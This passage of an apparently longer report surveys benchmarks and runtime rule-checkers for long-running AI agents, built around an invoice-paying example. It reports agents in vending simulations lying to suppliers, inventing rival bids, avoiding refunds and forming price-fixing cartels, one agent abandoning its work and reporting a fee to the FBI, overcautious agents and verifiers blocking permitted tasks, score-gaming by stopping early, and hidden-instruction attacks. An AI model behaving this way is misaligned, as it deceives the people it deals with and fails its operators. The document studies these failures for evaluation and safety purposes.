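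Benchmarks may overstate the length of the tasks that agents can complete at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The 80% horizons he extrapolates from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is rough, partly because Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's human times also come from people new to each task, who need longer than a company's own experts. OpenAI warns that its employees may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason for a firm to test an agent on its own work.

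The best argument for using these tests on an agent that never stops comes from the proof by induction that correct runs make a correct system. A test of single runs can provide evidence for the proof's condition on those runs if it checks both the payment and everything the run wrote to the store. It can't establish the other three conditions, which concern the store's initial state, outside interference, and the inbox.

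### What a reset hides

Each run of the invoice agent starts from an event e and a store s. Testing with resets and real operation apply the same agent to different pairs of these:

```
tests with a reset:   (e1, s0)   (e2, s0)   (e3, s0)   (e4, s0)  ...
real operation:       (e1, s0)   (e2, s1)   (e3, s2)   (e4, s3)  ...
```

In real operation, the second run starts with the store that the first run left (s1), the third with the store that the second left (s2), and so on. Every test episode starts with s0, so even a million more would cover new events but no other starting store. If the agent writes a note in its first run that a supplier's invoices no longer need approval, the reset deletes the note before it can cause harm in a later run.

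The firm can look for such notes at the end of each episode, but it has to know what to look for. A note like "the manager is usually happy with this supplier" is harder to recognise as harmful than "no approval needed", because its effect depends on how the agent interprets it in later runs. Starting episodes with old stores lets the firm test later pairs, but it doesn't show whether small errors grow from run to run, because the reset prevents the agent from building on its own mistakes.

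Benchmark designers deliberately leave out this kind of history. METR makes its tasks self-contained to be fair to both people and agents, but notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. Lee adds that real tasks are often connected and that their goals may change while people work on them.

Ending an episode also frees the agent from every obligation that falls due later. If the agent closes a dispute on Tuesday by promising a supplier payment on Friday, the tester may record a success that day, but in real operation the agent would still have to wake on Friday and pay. Because the tester starts every episode, the test also can't reveal failures that prevent a run from starting, such as a timer that never goes off or an email that never reaches the inbox.

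## Experiments that score continued operation

In a few experiments, the agent keeps running after each task, so its mistakes persist into later tasks. Several put the agent in charge of a simulated business, which requires many small, connected decisions and produces a balance that a program can read at the end.

### One vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has a language model run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders stock by email and sends a second model, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the weather and the day of the week. Each action advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours, so months of business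 take five to ten real hours.

The agent's prompt contains only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save notes elsewhere. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at that point: its cash, the money still in the machine and its unsold stock at the wholesale price. Each model had five runs, and one person did the job once. These are some of the results:

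| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

The means don't show how unreliable the agents were. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and those three must have ended with about $3,400 on average to produce its mean. o3-mini increased its net worth in four of five. An owner who can run the business only once might reasonably prefer o3-mini.

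The score can also favour an agent that gives up. In its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing but still ended with more money than GPT-4o did on average, because it stopped before paying many daily fees.

Most of the collapses began when the agent read an expected delivery date in a wholesaler's email and assumed on the morning of that date that the goods had arrived. It sent its helper to fill the machine, and the helper reported an error because the delivery came later in the day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. One Sonnet agent instead decided that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the $2 fee kept coming, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to do any more work. An o3-mini agent started describing its tool calls in text instead of making them, and it made none in the remaining messages, of which there were about 1,300.

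Recovery was rare but possible. An agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it noticed the date on a delivery email, tried again to fill the machine and made some sales.

Full prompts don't seem to explain why the agents failed. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's 30,000-token prompt filled up with the day it stopped selling, and found a correlation of only 0.17. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its prompt was full. The correlation rests on only nine models' averages, but GPT-4o mini also did worse with a 60,000-token prompt than with a 10,000-token one. A single false belief about the stock seems a better explanation, and it plays the same role as a false note in the invoice agent's store.

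The vending business tests the maintenance goal that the agent eventually refills the machine whenever it runs low. The fee penalizes failure to do so, though removing it didn't help GPT-4o mini, which appeared to get stuck waiting for the next day. The score does not cover any safety clause. A Claude 3.5 Haiku agent threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice over goods the supplier had already sent, and the threats themselves did not lower the agent's score.

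### A year of business, and how the agents made their money

Vending-Bench 2, from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, runs for a full simulated year. The headline score is again the mean of five runs, and the new version adds difficulties such as adversarial suppliers and delays, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens, and that only the final bank balance counts toward the score.

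Scores have risen quickly. Inc. reports scores of about $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn more than $60,000 in the year, so the record is less than a fifth of that estimate.

The agents made some of the money by lying. According to an unofficial summary on the site Claude World, Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it bought from no one else, although it had ordered from competitors, and got a 40% price cut. The summary also quotes the agent's review of its year, which listed "refund avoidance" among its successes and noted that not refunding customers had saved hundreds of dollars. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers during its record-setting test.

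In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines in the same place and can email one another. Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its competitors into a price-fixing cartel. In a later round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200. (Vending Times and TechRepublic attach the $11,182 to this competition, but TechFeed attributes it to the version in which an agent runs alone.)

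It is less clear how much the dishonesty contributed to the scores. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model still joined price cartels, though less than its predecessors, and otherwise showed none of their deception. It also earned less, as one would expect if lying raises earnings, but it did worse on another of the company's benchmarks too, so it may simply have been a weaker model for this kind of work. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that its successor in the tests again lied, telling a supplier about a cheaper competing offer that did not exist, and formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations.

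GPT-5.5's win over Opus 4.7 in the Arena is evidence that an agent can win honestly. GPT-5.5 did not lie to suppliers or deny refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The claim comes from Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI makes GPT-5.5, but he was citing Andon Labs' results.

A score based on bank balance treats a dollar gained by fraud the same as a dollar gained by selling crisps. It omits two requirements McCarthy wanted, that an agent's statements are true and that it keeps its promises. Andon Labs found violations of these requirements by reading what the agents wrote, and it reports them separately from the score. It could give a score of zero to any run that contains a lie, much as METR counts runs with cheating as failures, but then the ranking would depend on how well somebody had searched thousands of messages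 for lies.

Promised refunds are particularly hard to score because an agent that hasn't paid by the last day of the year might still have paid the day after. In this case, the agent's own review removed that doubt.

### Twenty machines and a simple competitor

The only obvious standard of comparison for the Vending-Bench scores is one person's afternoon of work. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with an ordinary program. Each ran 20 vending machines at factories, campuses, offices and other sites for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan. The machines share a warehouse, orders take about three days to arrive, and each visit to a machine costs 35 yuan. The researchers built the demand model from six months of sales at 99 real machines, though they had to assume how customers respond to prices.

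The competing program follows rules from inventory theory. It estimates demand from the last 30 days, orders enough to reach a target level and restocks each site weekly. Final net assets, in thousands of yuan, were:

| | Mean of three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 34 |
| Rule-based program (one run) | 211 | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 27 |
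| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 42 |

All 15 of the agents' runs made a profit, so none failed as completely as the worst runs of 2025. But only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the simple program, and it did so in all three of its runs. It cost about 80 times as much to run as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but its assets grew by 2.9 times as much.

Shi and colleagues also found that in 13 of the 15 runs, assets grew more slowly in days 136 to 165 than in days 16 to 45. This doesn't prove that the agents deteriorated, since the weather, holidays and stock on hand had also changed.

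In some of the logs, agents failed to learn. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse held only three. It corrected the mistake, then made the same four impossible requests on day 168. Kimi K3 ordered an identical bundle of 21 products six times in about a month. It ordered 80 more units of one product that had sold nothing in that time, when the warehouse already held 2,158.

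The benchmark reports several measures of how the business ran, so it tests more clauses than a bank balance alone would. One measure is the share of days on which a machine stood empty: 25% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and under 2% for DeepSeek. Both agents might satisfy the requirement that every empty machine is eventually refilled, but DeepSeek keeps its machines available far more of the time. The benchmark also tests a safety clause by fining an agent 1,000 yuan for each expired product it sells, far more than a snack could earn.

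### Waiting for the right moment

A vending agent always has something useful to do. The invoice agent spends most of its time waiting, and Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *SentinelBench*, tested whether agents can wait. Their 100 tasks take place in ten imitation websites, including an email service, a calendar and a stock-trading site, where scripted events change the pages while the agent watches. A typical instruction is to watch a share price and tell the user when it reaches $520. The user's request combines two requirements:

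```
¬notify W condition          never report before the condition is true
F condition → F notify       if the condition ever becomes true, report it
```

In 38 tasks the agent only has to watch and report. In another 42 it also has to act, for example by opening messages to look for an attachment or applying for a job when a suitable one appears. In the remaining 20 the condition never becomes true, and the agent succeeds if it is still watching when time runs out. Without those 20 tasks, an agent could pass most of the watching tasks by ignoring the page and reporting nine and a half minutes into every ten-minute task.

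The researchers gave each model one of two tools for waiting. With `sleep`, the agent pauses for a number of seconds it chooses. With `wait_for`, the agent describes a condition, and ordinary code compares the page with its earlier state once a second. The code calls the model only when the page has changed, to check whether the change meets the condition.

| Model and tool | Condition never true | Watch and report | Watch and act | All tasks |
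|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, `wait_for` | 95% | 92% | 50% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4, `sleep` | 70% | 76% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-4o, `sleep` | 100% | 53% | 14% | 46% |

GPT-4o's overall score is misleadingly high because 20 of its 46 successes came from tasks that an agent can pass by never reporting anything, just as a crashed agent meets every safety clause. The columns therefore have to be reported separately.

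GPT-5.4 with `sleep` failed in a different way, sometimes stopping its watch early and reporting that the event had not happened, which was true but not what the user had asked for. When Maldaner and colleagues stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, the success rate with `sleep` fell from 68% to 56%, mostly because the agent gave up too soon. With `wait_for`, it fell from 75% to 69%.

The cost of `sleep` also grew almost in proportion to the time, from a median of $1.17 per task to $4.65. At that rate, watching one page for a day would cost well over $100. The median with `wait_for` was only $0.48 because the model did little while nothing changed, though it responded slightly more slowly, in 55 seconds rather than 39. Both used the same model, so the difference came entirely from the software around it. This supports Anthropic's advice to let an agent stay idle until an event wakes it.

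SentinelBench measures the time between an event and the agent's response, so unlike a year-end balance, it can test requirements with deadlines. However, it tests them only over short waits and resets the website after each task. Most of its conditions also stay true once they become true, whereas the invoice agent has to notice temporary ones, such as a stop order that the owner withdraws an hour later.

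Longer waits are hard to test because a browser depends on a real clock, so a 40-minute task takes up to 40 minutes. Maldaner and colleagues point to another benchmark, GAIA2, which jumps to the next event whenever the agent sleeps. A tester could use the same method to put months between an invoice agent's promise to a supplier and the promise's due date.

### Keeping to a goal and living with earlier work

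Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its original goal. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in their instructions and then pressured them to pursue competing ones. Every model drifted to some degree, though the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. A year in Vending-Bench 2 takes at least 600 times as many tokens.

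The firm could test whether the invoice agent still follows its clauses after months of suppliers pleading that their bills are urgent. It could send the agent the same unapproved invoice in the first week, the tenth and the fiftieth. Drift is a change in how often the agent gives in, so the firm would need to test many copies of the agent at each age.

Software maintenance is an easier way to test inherited work, because a program can check the result after every change. The agent adds a feature to a codebase, then adds each later feature to the code it has already written. The tests for existing features act as an invariant, and the tests for the new feature act as a postcondition. Clumsy code may pass every test and still make the next change harder, as a careless note does for the invoice agent. The agent has to keep its own code throughout, because replacing it with a correct version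 after each change would turn the test into a series of separate episodes.

### The effect of the stopping point

The tester chooses when each of these experiments stops, and that choice affects the result. The original Vending-Bench stopped after 2,000 messages, so an agent that used more messages each day had fewer days to earn money. The longest run, by o3-mini, lasted 222 days. The second version removes this problem by running for a fixed year.

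Counting only the bank balance introduces another problem. Suppose one agent ends the year with $8,000 and an empty machine, and another with $7,000 and $1,500 worth of stock. The first scores higher, even though the second is in a better position to open the next morning. An agent that knows the end date can raise its score by not buying stock in the last few weeks, which would be a serious fault in a continuing business.

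AutoVend counts stock at its purchase price, so the agent has no such reason to reduce its stock. But it also counts Kimi K3's 2,158 unwanted items at full price until they expire.

A business that grew steadily can also end with the same final number as one that did well for three months and then stood still. A mean of five runs gives little information about rare disasters. If a model gets through all five without a collapse, the 95% upper bound on its chance of collapsing in the next run is 45%.

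### Scoring what the agent has stored

An agent can do well on all these measures while its store fills up with faults that have not yet caused harm. Ding and colleagues therefore propose a protocol that examines the store itself, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol. It starts from five invariants on how the agent handles its state. For the invoice agent they might mean the following:

| Invariant | Example |
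|---|---|
| Authority monotonicity | A supplier's claim that it needs no approval does not become a permission when the agent summarises it. |
| Scope non-expansion | A manager's standing approval for one supplier does not spread to others. |
| Deletion propagation | When the firm deletes a supplier's old bank details, copies in the agent's notes go too. |
| Provenance preservation | Each note keeps a link to the message it came from, and the date. |
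| Rollback traceability | If a note proves false, the firm can find every payment that relied on it. |

The first version, AOEP-v0, defines formats for event streams and for snapshots of the agent's state. It scores how the state changes and whether the agent can repair it, whereas most tests of agent memory score the quality of the agent's answers.

This difference matters when an agent corrects only one copy of a record. In March a manager approves all of a supplier's invoices in advance, and the agent records this in its notes and in a monthly summary. In May the manager withdraws the approval, and the agent corrects the note but not the summary. If someone asks whether the supplier has advance approval, the agent may find the corrected note, answer "no", and pass a test of its memory. But a snapshot taken after the May event would still contain the old permission, and a later run could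 find it and pay an invoice because of it.

These invariants specify what each run may leave behind for the next, a part of an ongoing specification that the vending and waiting experiments leave out. Checking them requires records, some of which existing memory software does not expose, as the protocol's small pilot illustrated. If the software doesn't record where a note came from, a tester can't tell whether the agent preserved its origin, and the verdict stays undecided however long the test lasts.

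The pilot demonstrates the method but does not rank agents. Ding and colleagues list running the protocol on real systems among the open problems, and they call rollback the rarest capability in the work they surveyed. Passing would not show that an agent does its job, because an agent that stores nothing satisfies all five invariants but has no record of the disputes it has opened.

### Service over a lifetime

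Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Large*, distinguish a long task, which has one objective however many hours it takes, from a long-lived setting, in which people, rules and records persist while objectives come and go. By this definition, a year of maximising one bank balance is closer to a long task. Some benchmarks now use sequences of connected tasks, but Dou and colleagues say that none captures the full course of long-term service, in which goals change, information accumulates and the agent has to adapt its own methods.

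Dou and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks after a computing cluster. The agent has learned how the cluster normally behaves while training one type of model. The team then plans to train another type, for which the agent's alarms and diagnostic procedures are unsuitable. No task has failed yet and nobody has asked for a change, but a good long-term agent would notice the mismatch and revise its procedures before the new work began. The researchers call this a lifecycle task, because its purpose is to maintain the conditions for later tasks.

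The invoice agent would face the same situation if the firm appointed a new finance manager or the tax rules changed. The Approval clause doesn't determine who counts as a manager, so somebody has to keep the list of managers up to date. A tester could include such changes in a simulated year and count the wrong payments the agent makes before it adjusts to each one.

Testing whether an agent finds useful work that nobody requested is harder, because a program cannot check initiative the way it checks a balance. Dou and colleagues want evaluations to cover initiative too, but they offer a framework, not a benchmark. An agent that rewrites its own approval procedure because it expects the firm's needs to change may be showing the adaptability they want, or it may be breaking the Approval clause. The tester can distinguish the two only if the specification also states which of its own procedures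 the agent may change and who must agree.

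## Experiments on checking and enforcing temporal rules while agents act

Tests that score a final state or a balance detect a wrong payment only after the money has been sent. Researchers have built programs that check each tool call against written rules before it takes effect. A typical rule is the invoice agent's Approval clause, which forbids paying an invoice before a manager approves it.

### One rule, from a sentence to a tool call

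Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C. Its rule language has the predicates Before, After and Seq for the order of tool calls, and Forall and Exists for single calls. The Approval clause would look roughly like this:

```
Before( pay(invoice = i),          the call that the rule restricts
        True,                      the rule covers every such call
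        approve(invoice = j),      the call that must have come earlier
        i == j )                   both calls concern the same invoice
```

Agent-C records every tool call, with its input and output, in a trace. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into one logical formula. It then runs an SMT solver, a program that determines whether such a formula can be true. Agent-C allows the call only if the solver finds that some continuation of the trace would satisfy all the rules.

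If the agent has read invoice 417 and proposes to pay it without an approval, Agent-C refuses the call. The rule requires an approval earlier in the trace, and later actions can't change that part of the trace. A monitor would reach the verdict "violated" by the same reasoning, but Agent-C applies it before the payment happens.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, use an automaton instead. Their system, ContrAgent, takes rules in temporal logic on finite traces. For invoice 417, the Approval clause becomes an automaton with three states:

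| Current state | After an approval | After a payment | After any other call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Approved | Violated | Waiting |
| Approved | Approved | Approved | Approved |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Before each call, ContrAgent works out which state the automaton would enter next. If that state is "Violated", ContrAgent rejects the call and removes it from the trace, so the automaton stays in "Waiting" and the agent can try something else.

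For an agent that runs for years, ContrAgent has the advantage that its work per call doesn't grow with the length of the trace, whereas Agent-C's formula gets longer with every event. But Agent-C needs only one rule for all invoices, because the condition i == j matches each payment to its own approval. With an automaton like the one above, the firm would need a separate copy of the automaton for each invoice.

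Both systems also try to get the agent working again after they refuse an action. If Agent-C has access to the model's word-by-word probabilities, it discards the rejected call and generates another from that point. Commercial providers don't give full access to these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C resends the whole prompt. If Agent-C runs out of attempts, it sends the model an error message. ContrAgent tells the model which rule it would have broken and, where possible, what to do first. A rule can also specify a substitute action or refer the matter to a person.

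A manager may approve an invoice on Tuesday, and a new run of the invoice agent may pay it on Friday. If the trace starts afresh with each run, the checker will refuse this legitimate payment. To avoid this, the firm could keep one trace for all runs, or the rule could look up the approval in the firm's records. Agent-C allows such lookups but assumes that no other process is changing the records. Overlapping runs, like the two that paid invoice 417 twice, can easily break that assumption.

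### Results on customer-service tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, with 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. They compared it with AgentSpec, in which each rule consists of a triggering event, a condition and a response, and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges the agent's calls against the written policy. These are the results for the shop:

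| Model and checker | Kept the rules | Kept the rules and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, no checker | 38% | 26% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84% | 37% |
| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no checker | 93% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80% |
| GPT-5, no checker | 92% | 71% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 74% |

Kamath and colleagues prove that every Agent-C session that ends normally complies with the encoded rules, so its 100% compliance score mainly confirms that the software works as the proof assumes. The completion rates are more informative, because a checker that refused every call would also score 100% for compliance. On the airline tasks, Agent-C raised completion from 42% to 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 38% to 43% for GPT-5. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec completed slightly more of these tasks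 than Agent-C (39% versus 36%).

In another 34 tasks, a simulated customer tried to get something the policy forbids, such as cancelling another person's order. Without a checker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of the shop tasks. With Agent-C, no model did so in any task.

The AgentSpec results come from researchers who developed a competing system and also wrote the rules that AgentSpec enforced. AgentSpec's designers, Wang, Poskitt and Sun, reported that it prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents and all hazardous actions by agents controlling simulated robots. These figures appear in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies.

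Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of tasks with explicit operating procedures from banks, hotels, libraries and four other kinds of organisation. The procedure permits some of the requests and forbids others. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent grew out of. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model, the averages were:

| | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
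|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| A second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Agents that had the procedure in their prompt became too cautious, especially when the procedure was long. They completed 87% of permitted tasks when it had one or two rules, but 18% when it had ten or more. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the prompted agent's rate of correct blocking fell from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. Even under ContrAgent, the weaker model completed fewer of the permitted tasks than the stronger one, at 68%.

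That stability is a strong argument for formal rules, since a model update doesn't invalidate a proof about the code that checks payments. The rules are also explicit, so a manager can read and object to them, and software can check them for conflicts before the agent starts. ContrAgent runs this conflict check on its whole library of rules.

### Duties and deadlines

Refusing calls is enough to enforce the Approval clause, but it can't make the agent do something that the firm requires.

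Agent-C's After predicate can express that every payment needs a ledger entry later in the same session. If the model tries to finish without making the entry, the solver finds that the trace cannot end there, and Agent-C marks the session as ended in error. The entry is still missing, and the proof of compliance doesn't cover sessions that end this way.

ContrAgent treats such a duty as pending, reminds the model of it at the end of the session, and records a violation if the model still doesn't act. It can also enforce a rule that a certain call must come next by rejecting every other call, though the agent can still choose to make no call at all.

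*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a checker that counts deadlines in tool calls. The paper tests it on an example from Google's Agent Development Kit, a small weather service made of three agents. One rule says that when the main agent hands a conversation to the greeting agent, the next tool call must be the greeting and the one after that must hand the conversation back. The checker reports violations but doesn't block them. It reported none in ten runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents. When a small model ran two of the agents, it reported several kinds of mistake in the order of calls. Ten runs without a reported violation are weak evidence, since the 95% upper bound on the chance of a violation in each run is 26%.

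| | Response to a violation | When a duty falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Refuses the call and generates another | At the end of the session |
| AgentSpec | Blocks, redirects or logs the action | Checks only the actions so far |
| ContrAgent, during a session | Blocks, redirects or refers to a person | At the next action or the end of the session |
| ContrAgent, on a recorded trace | Reports it | By the end of the record |
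| The weather-service checker | Reports it | After a fixed number of tool calls |

None of these experiments tests a deadline in days, such as the firm's five days to answer an invoice. ContrAgent's software can measure the time since an event, but Xiao and colleagues leave time out of their formal model. ContrAgent evaluates its rules only when an event occurs, and the weather-service checker's clock advances only when an agent calls a tool. If the agent crashed, neither would detect a missed deadline, so the firm would have to add a timer.

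Duties due at the end of a session also suit an always-on agent poorly. If the firm keeps one trace for all runs, the session never ends, so the duty never falls due. If each run has its own trace, the checker will report a violation whenever a run ends with a dispute still open, even if the agent plans to return to it in the morning. The end of a run works as a deadline for a ledger entry, but not for settling a dispute, which may take several runs.

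### Checks on recorded traces

The same automata can also check a trace after the session ends. Xiao and colleagues applied 37 rules to 4,464 recorded conversations from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the type of business, but it broke a rule in at least one attempt at each of those tasks.

Nearly all of this came from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke it in 97–99% of its successful conversations. Without that rule, the share of tasks it completed correctly in all four attempts rises to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three types of business. A firm should not simply add up violations, because breaking this rule may be harmless while a single unapproved payment may do harm. The checker also found more worrying habits, such as o4-mini often acting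 in telecom tasks before looking up the customer's data usage.

Recorded traces can also show what the rules miss. On SOPBench recordings from 23 models, ContrAgent wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of acceptable traces for 19 models, but it caught only about 75% of 5,435 unsafe traces. Xiao and colleagues then corrected its errors about whether the main action had succeeded, which was the most important event, and the share of unsafe traces caught rose by only 0.3 percentage points. They conclude that the rules were incomplete. A firm that adopts a formal checker therefore still needs people or other software to look for misconduct that no rule covers.

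Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded runs in which attackers had hidden instructions in emails and other data the agent read. By their count, the checker reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. They treated an attack as stopped at the first blocked call, but a live agent would have continued, and a recording can't show what it would have done next.

### Translating a policy into formal rules

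Somebody has to write the rules, and most firms employ nobody who knows temporal logic. A language model could translate the firm's policy, but it may produce a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning. Here are three possible translations of "pay an invoice only after a manager approves it":

```
¬pay W approve         no payment comes before an approval
¬pay U approve         the same, and an approval must eventually come
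G (approve → F pay)    a payment follows every approval
```

The first is right. Under the second, an agent that correctly leaves an unapproved invoice unpaid violates the rule when the session ends. Under the third, an agent can pay an invoice that nobody ever approves. All three are grammatical, and a checker would enforce any of them.

Dantas and colleagues regard translation into formal language as the main bottleneck in making agents verifiably safe. They cite Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a formal language for planning software. GPT-4o's output was grammatical 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

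These numbers may be too pessimistic for the invoice firm. GPT-4o is an old model, and a planning problem is a different kind of text from a rule about the order of two actions. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the τ-bench shop policy into Agent-C's language. With these rules, an agent using Qwen3-8B complied in every task and completed 42.11% of them, the same as with rules written by hand. The translated rules contained some superfluous checks. But this was only one policy, and the two sets of rules could still differ in a situation that none of the 115 tasks contains.

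ContrAgent also uses a language model to draft rules, then translates each formula back into ordinary language so a person can compare it with the original. This would probably expose the third formula above. The difference between the first two is easier to overlook, so the firm should also test each rule on a few short traces whose correct verdicts it already knows.

Even a perfect translation depends on naming events correctly. To enforce a policy requiring customer confirmation, Kamath and colleagues gave their agents an extra tool that only records the confirmation in the trace. A rule can then require a call to this tool before a purchase. But if the agent's model decides when to call it, the rule guarantees only that consent was recorded before the purchase, and the model may have misunderstood the customer. For payments, the firm would do better to have managers approve invoices in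 a system that the agent can read but not change. The checker could then look up the approval instead of relying on the model's reading of an email.

Some requirements can't become rules of this kind. Xiao and colleagues limited their 37 rules to what can be determined from the names, contents and order of tool calls. They left out rules that depend on facts in the company's database, and they say that harm in free text needs a separate check. The invoice firm could formalise "never pay twice", but it would struggle to formalise "don't mislead a supplier about why payment is late".

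### When refusals stop useful work

A verifier can prevent violations and still leave the agent unable to do its job. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The Verifier Tax*, using 2,970 attempts at τ-bench tasks by two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The verifier judged each proposed action and could send it back for revision. It intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the policy, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks correctly and within the policy.

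The agents rarely recovered from a refusal. After at least one intervention, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21% of tasks in the simpler setting, and success was close to zero in the complex shop tasks. The checks also multiplied the number of tokens by 2.0 to 2.8. In many of the remaining violations, the agent made up a customer's identifier instead of confirming who the customer was.

This verifier was the same language model as the agent, with the policy in its prompt, not a formal checker. After three attempts at an action, the system let the last proposal through even if the verifier still objected. Sah and colleagues describe the 94% both as a share of actions and as a share of attempts. The low completion rate isn't all due to the verifier, because small models do badly on these tasks anyway. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B without any checker completed only 11% of the shop tasks within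 the rules.

The other experiments suggest that completion depends heavily on the kind of checker. It fell sharply with DynaGuard and with the second model on SOPBench, both language models that judge each call. AgentSpec and Agent-C both raised Qwen3-32B's completion rate, and ContrAgent left its agent's almost unchanged. This is probably because judging models reject many legitimate calls, while a precise rule rejects only the calls that break it. Agent-C also generates another call after a refusal, so the agent is less likely to get stuck.

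However, the best results for formal checkers come from their own designers, on benchmarks with unusually clear policies. An ordinary firm's rules will fit its work less well. Suppose a manager approves an invoice by telephone and nobody records it. The checker will correctly refuse the payment. The firm loses a little time if the agent then escalates the invoice, but it may also have to pay a late fee if the agent keeps proposing the same payment until it reaches its limit on tool calls. A test of the checker should therefore include approvals that are missing, late or recorded under the wrong number, and count how many of those invoices the agent still settles.

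### Weak evidence, and mostly about tasks that end

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, a system from medical research, to rate the evidence for nine main claims in this field. Seven received the lowest rating, "Very Low", meaning the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The seven include the translation rates of 24.8% to 34.2%, the finding about 94% and 5%, and the claim that runtime enforcement achieves full compliance in closed settings. Each rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

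The ratings are lenient in one respect, because Dantas and colleagues started every claim at "High" and then marked it down, whereas GRADE normally starts observational studies at "Low". The review also has gaps. Its first search, in May, missed ten eligible studies that the reviewers found when they repeated the search in September 2026.

The review defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions and a safe plan as one whose finite trace satisfies the rules. These definitions suit the review's studies, in which an agent typically has a task to complete, but they are the more serious limitation for an always-on agent. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of five to 30 actions, and the invoice agent could take more than that in a morning.

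For safety clauses, the results should carry over fairly well to longer operation. A payment without approval is a violation whether it is the agent's tenth action or its millionth, and the code that refuses it doesn't change as the agent's notes accumulate. The firm could reasonably put its Approval, Single payment and Stop clauses in such a checker now, provided every payment goes through it and the records it uses are accurate. There is much less evidence for the Settlement and Reports clauses. None of these experiments ran a checker alongside one agent for months, with disputes staying open across runs and managers changing the rules between them.

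## Deployed agents in usage data, field trials and incident reports

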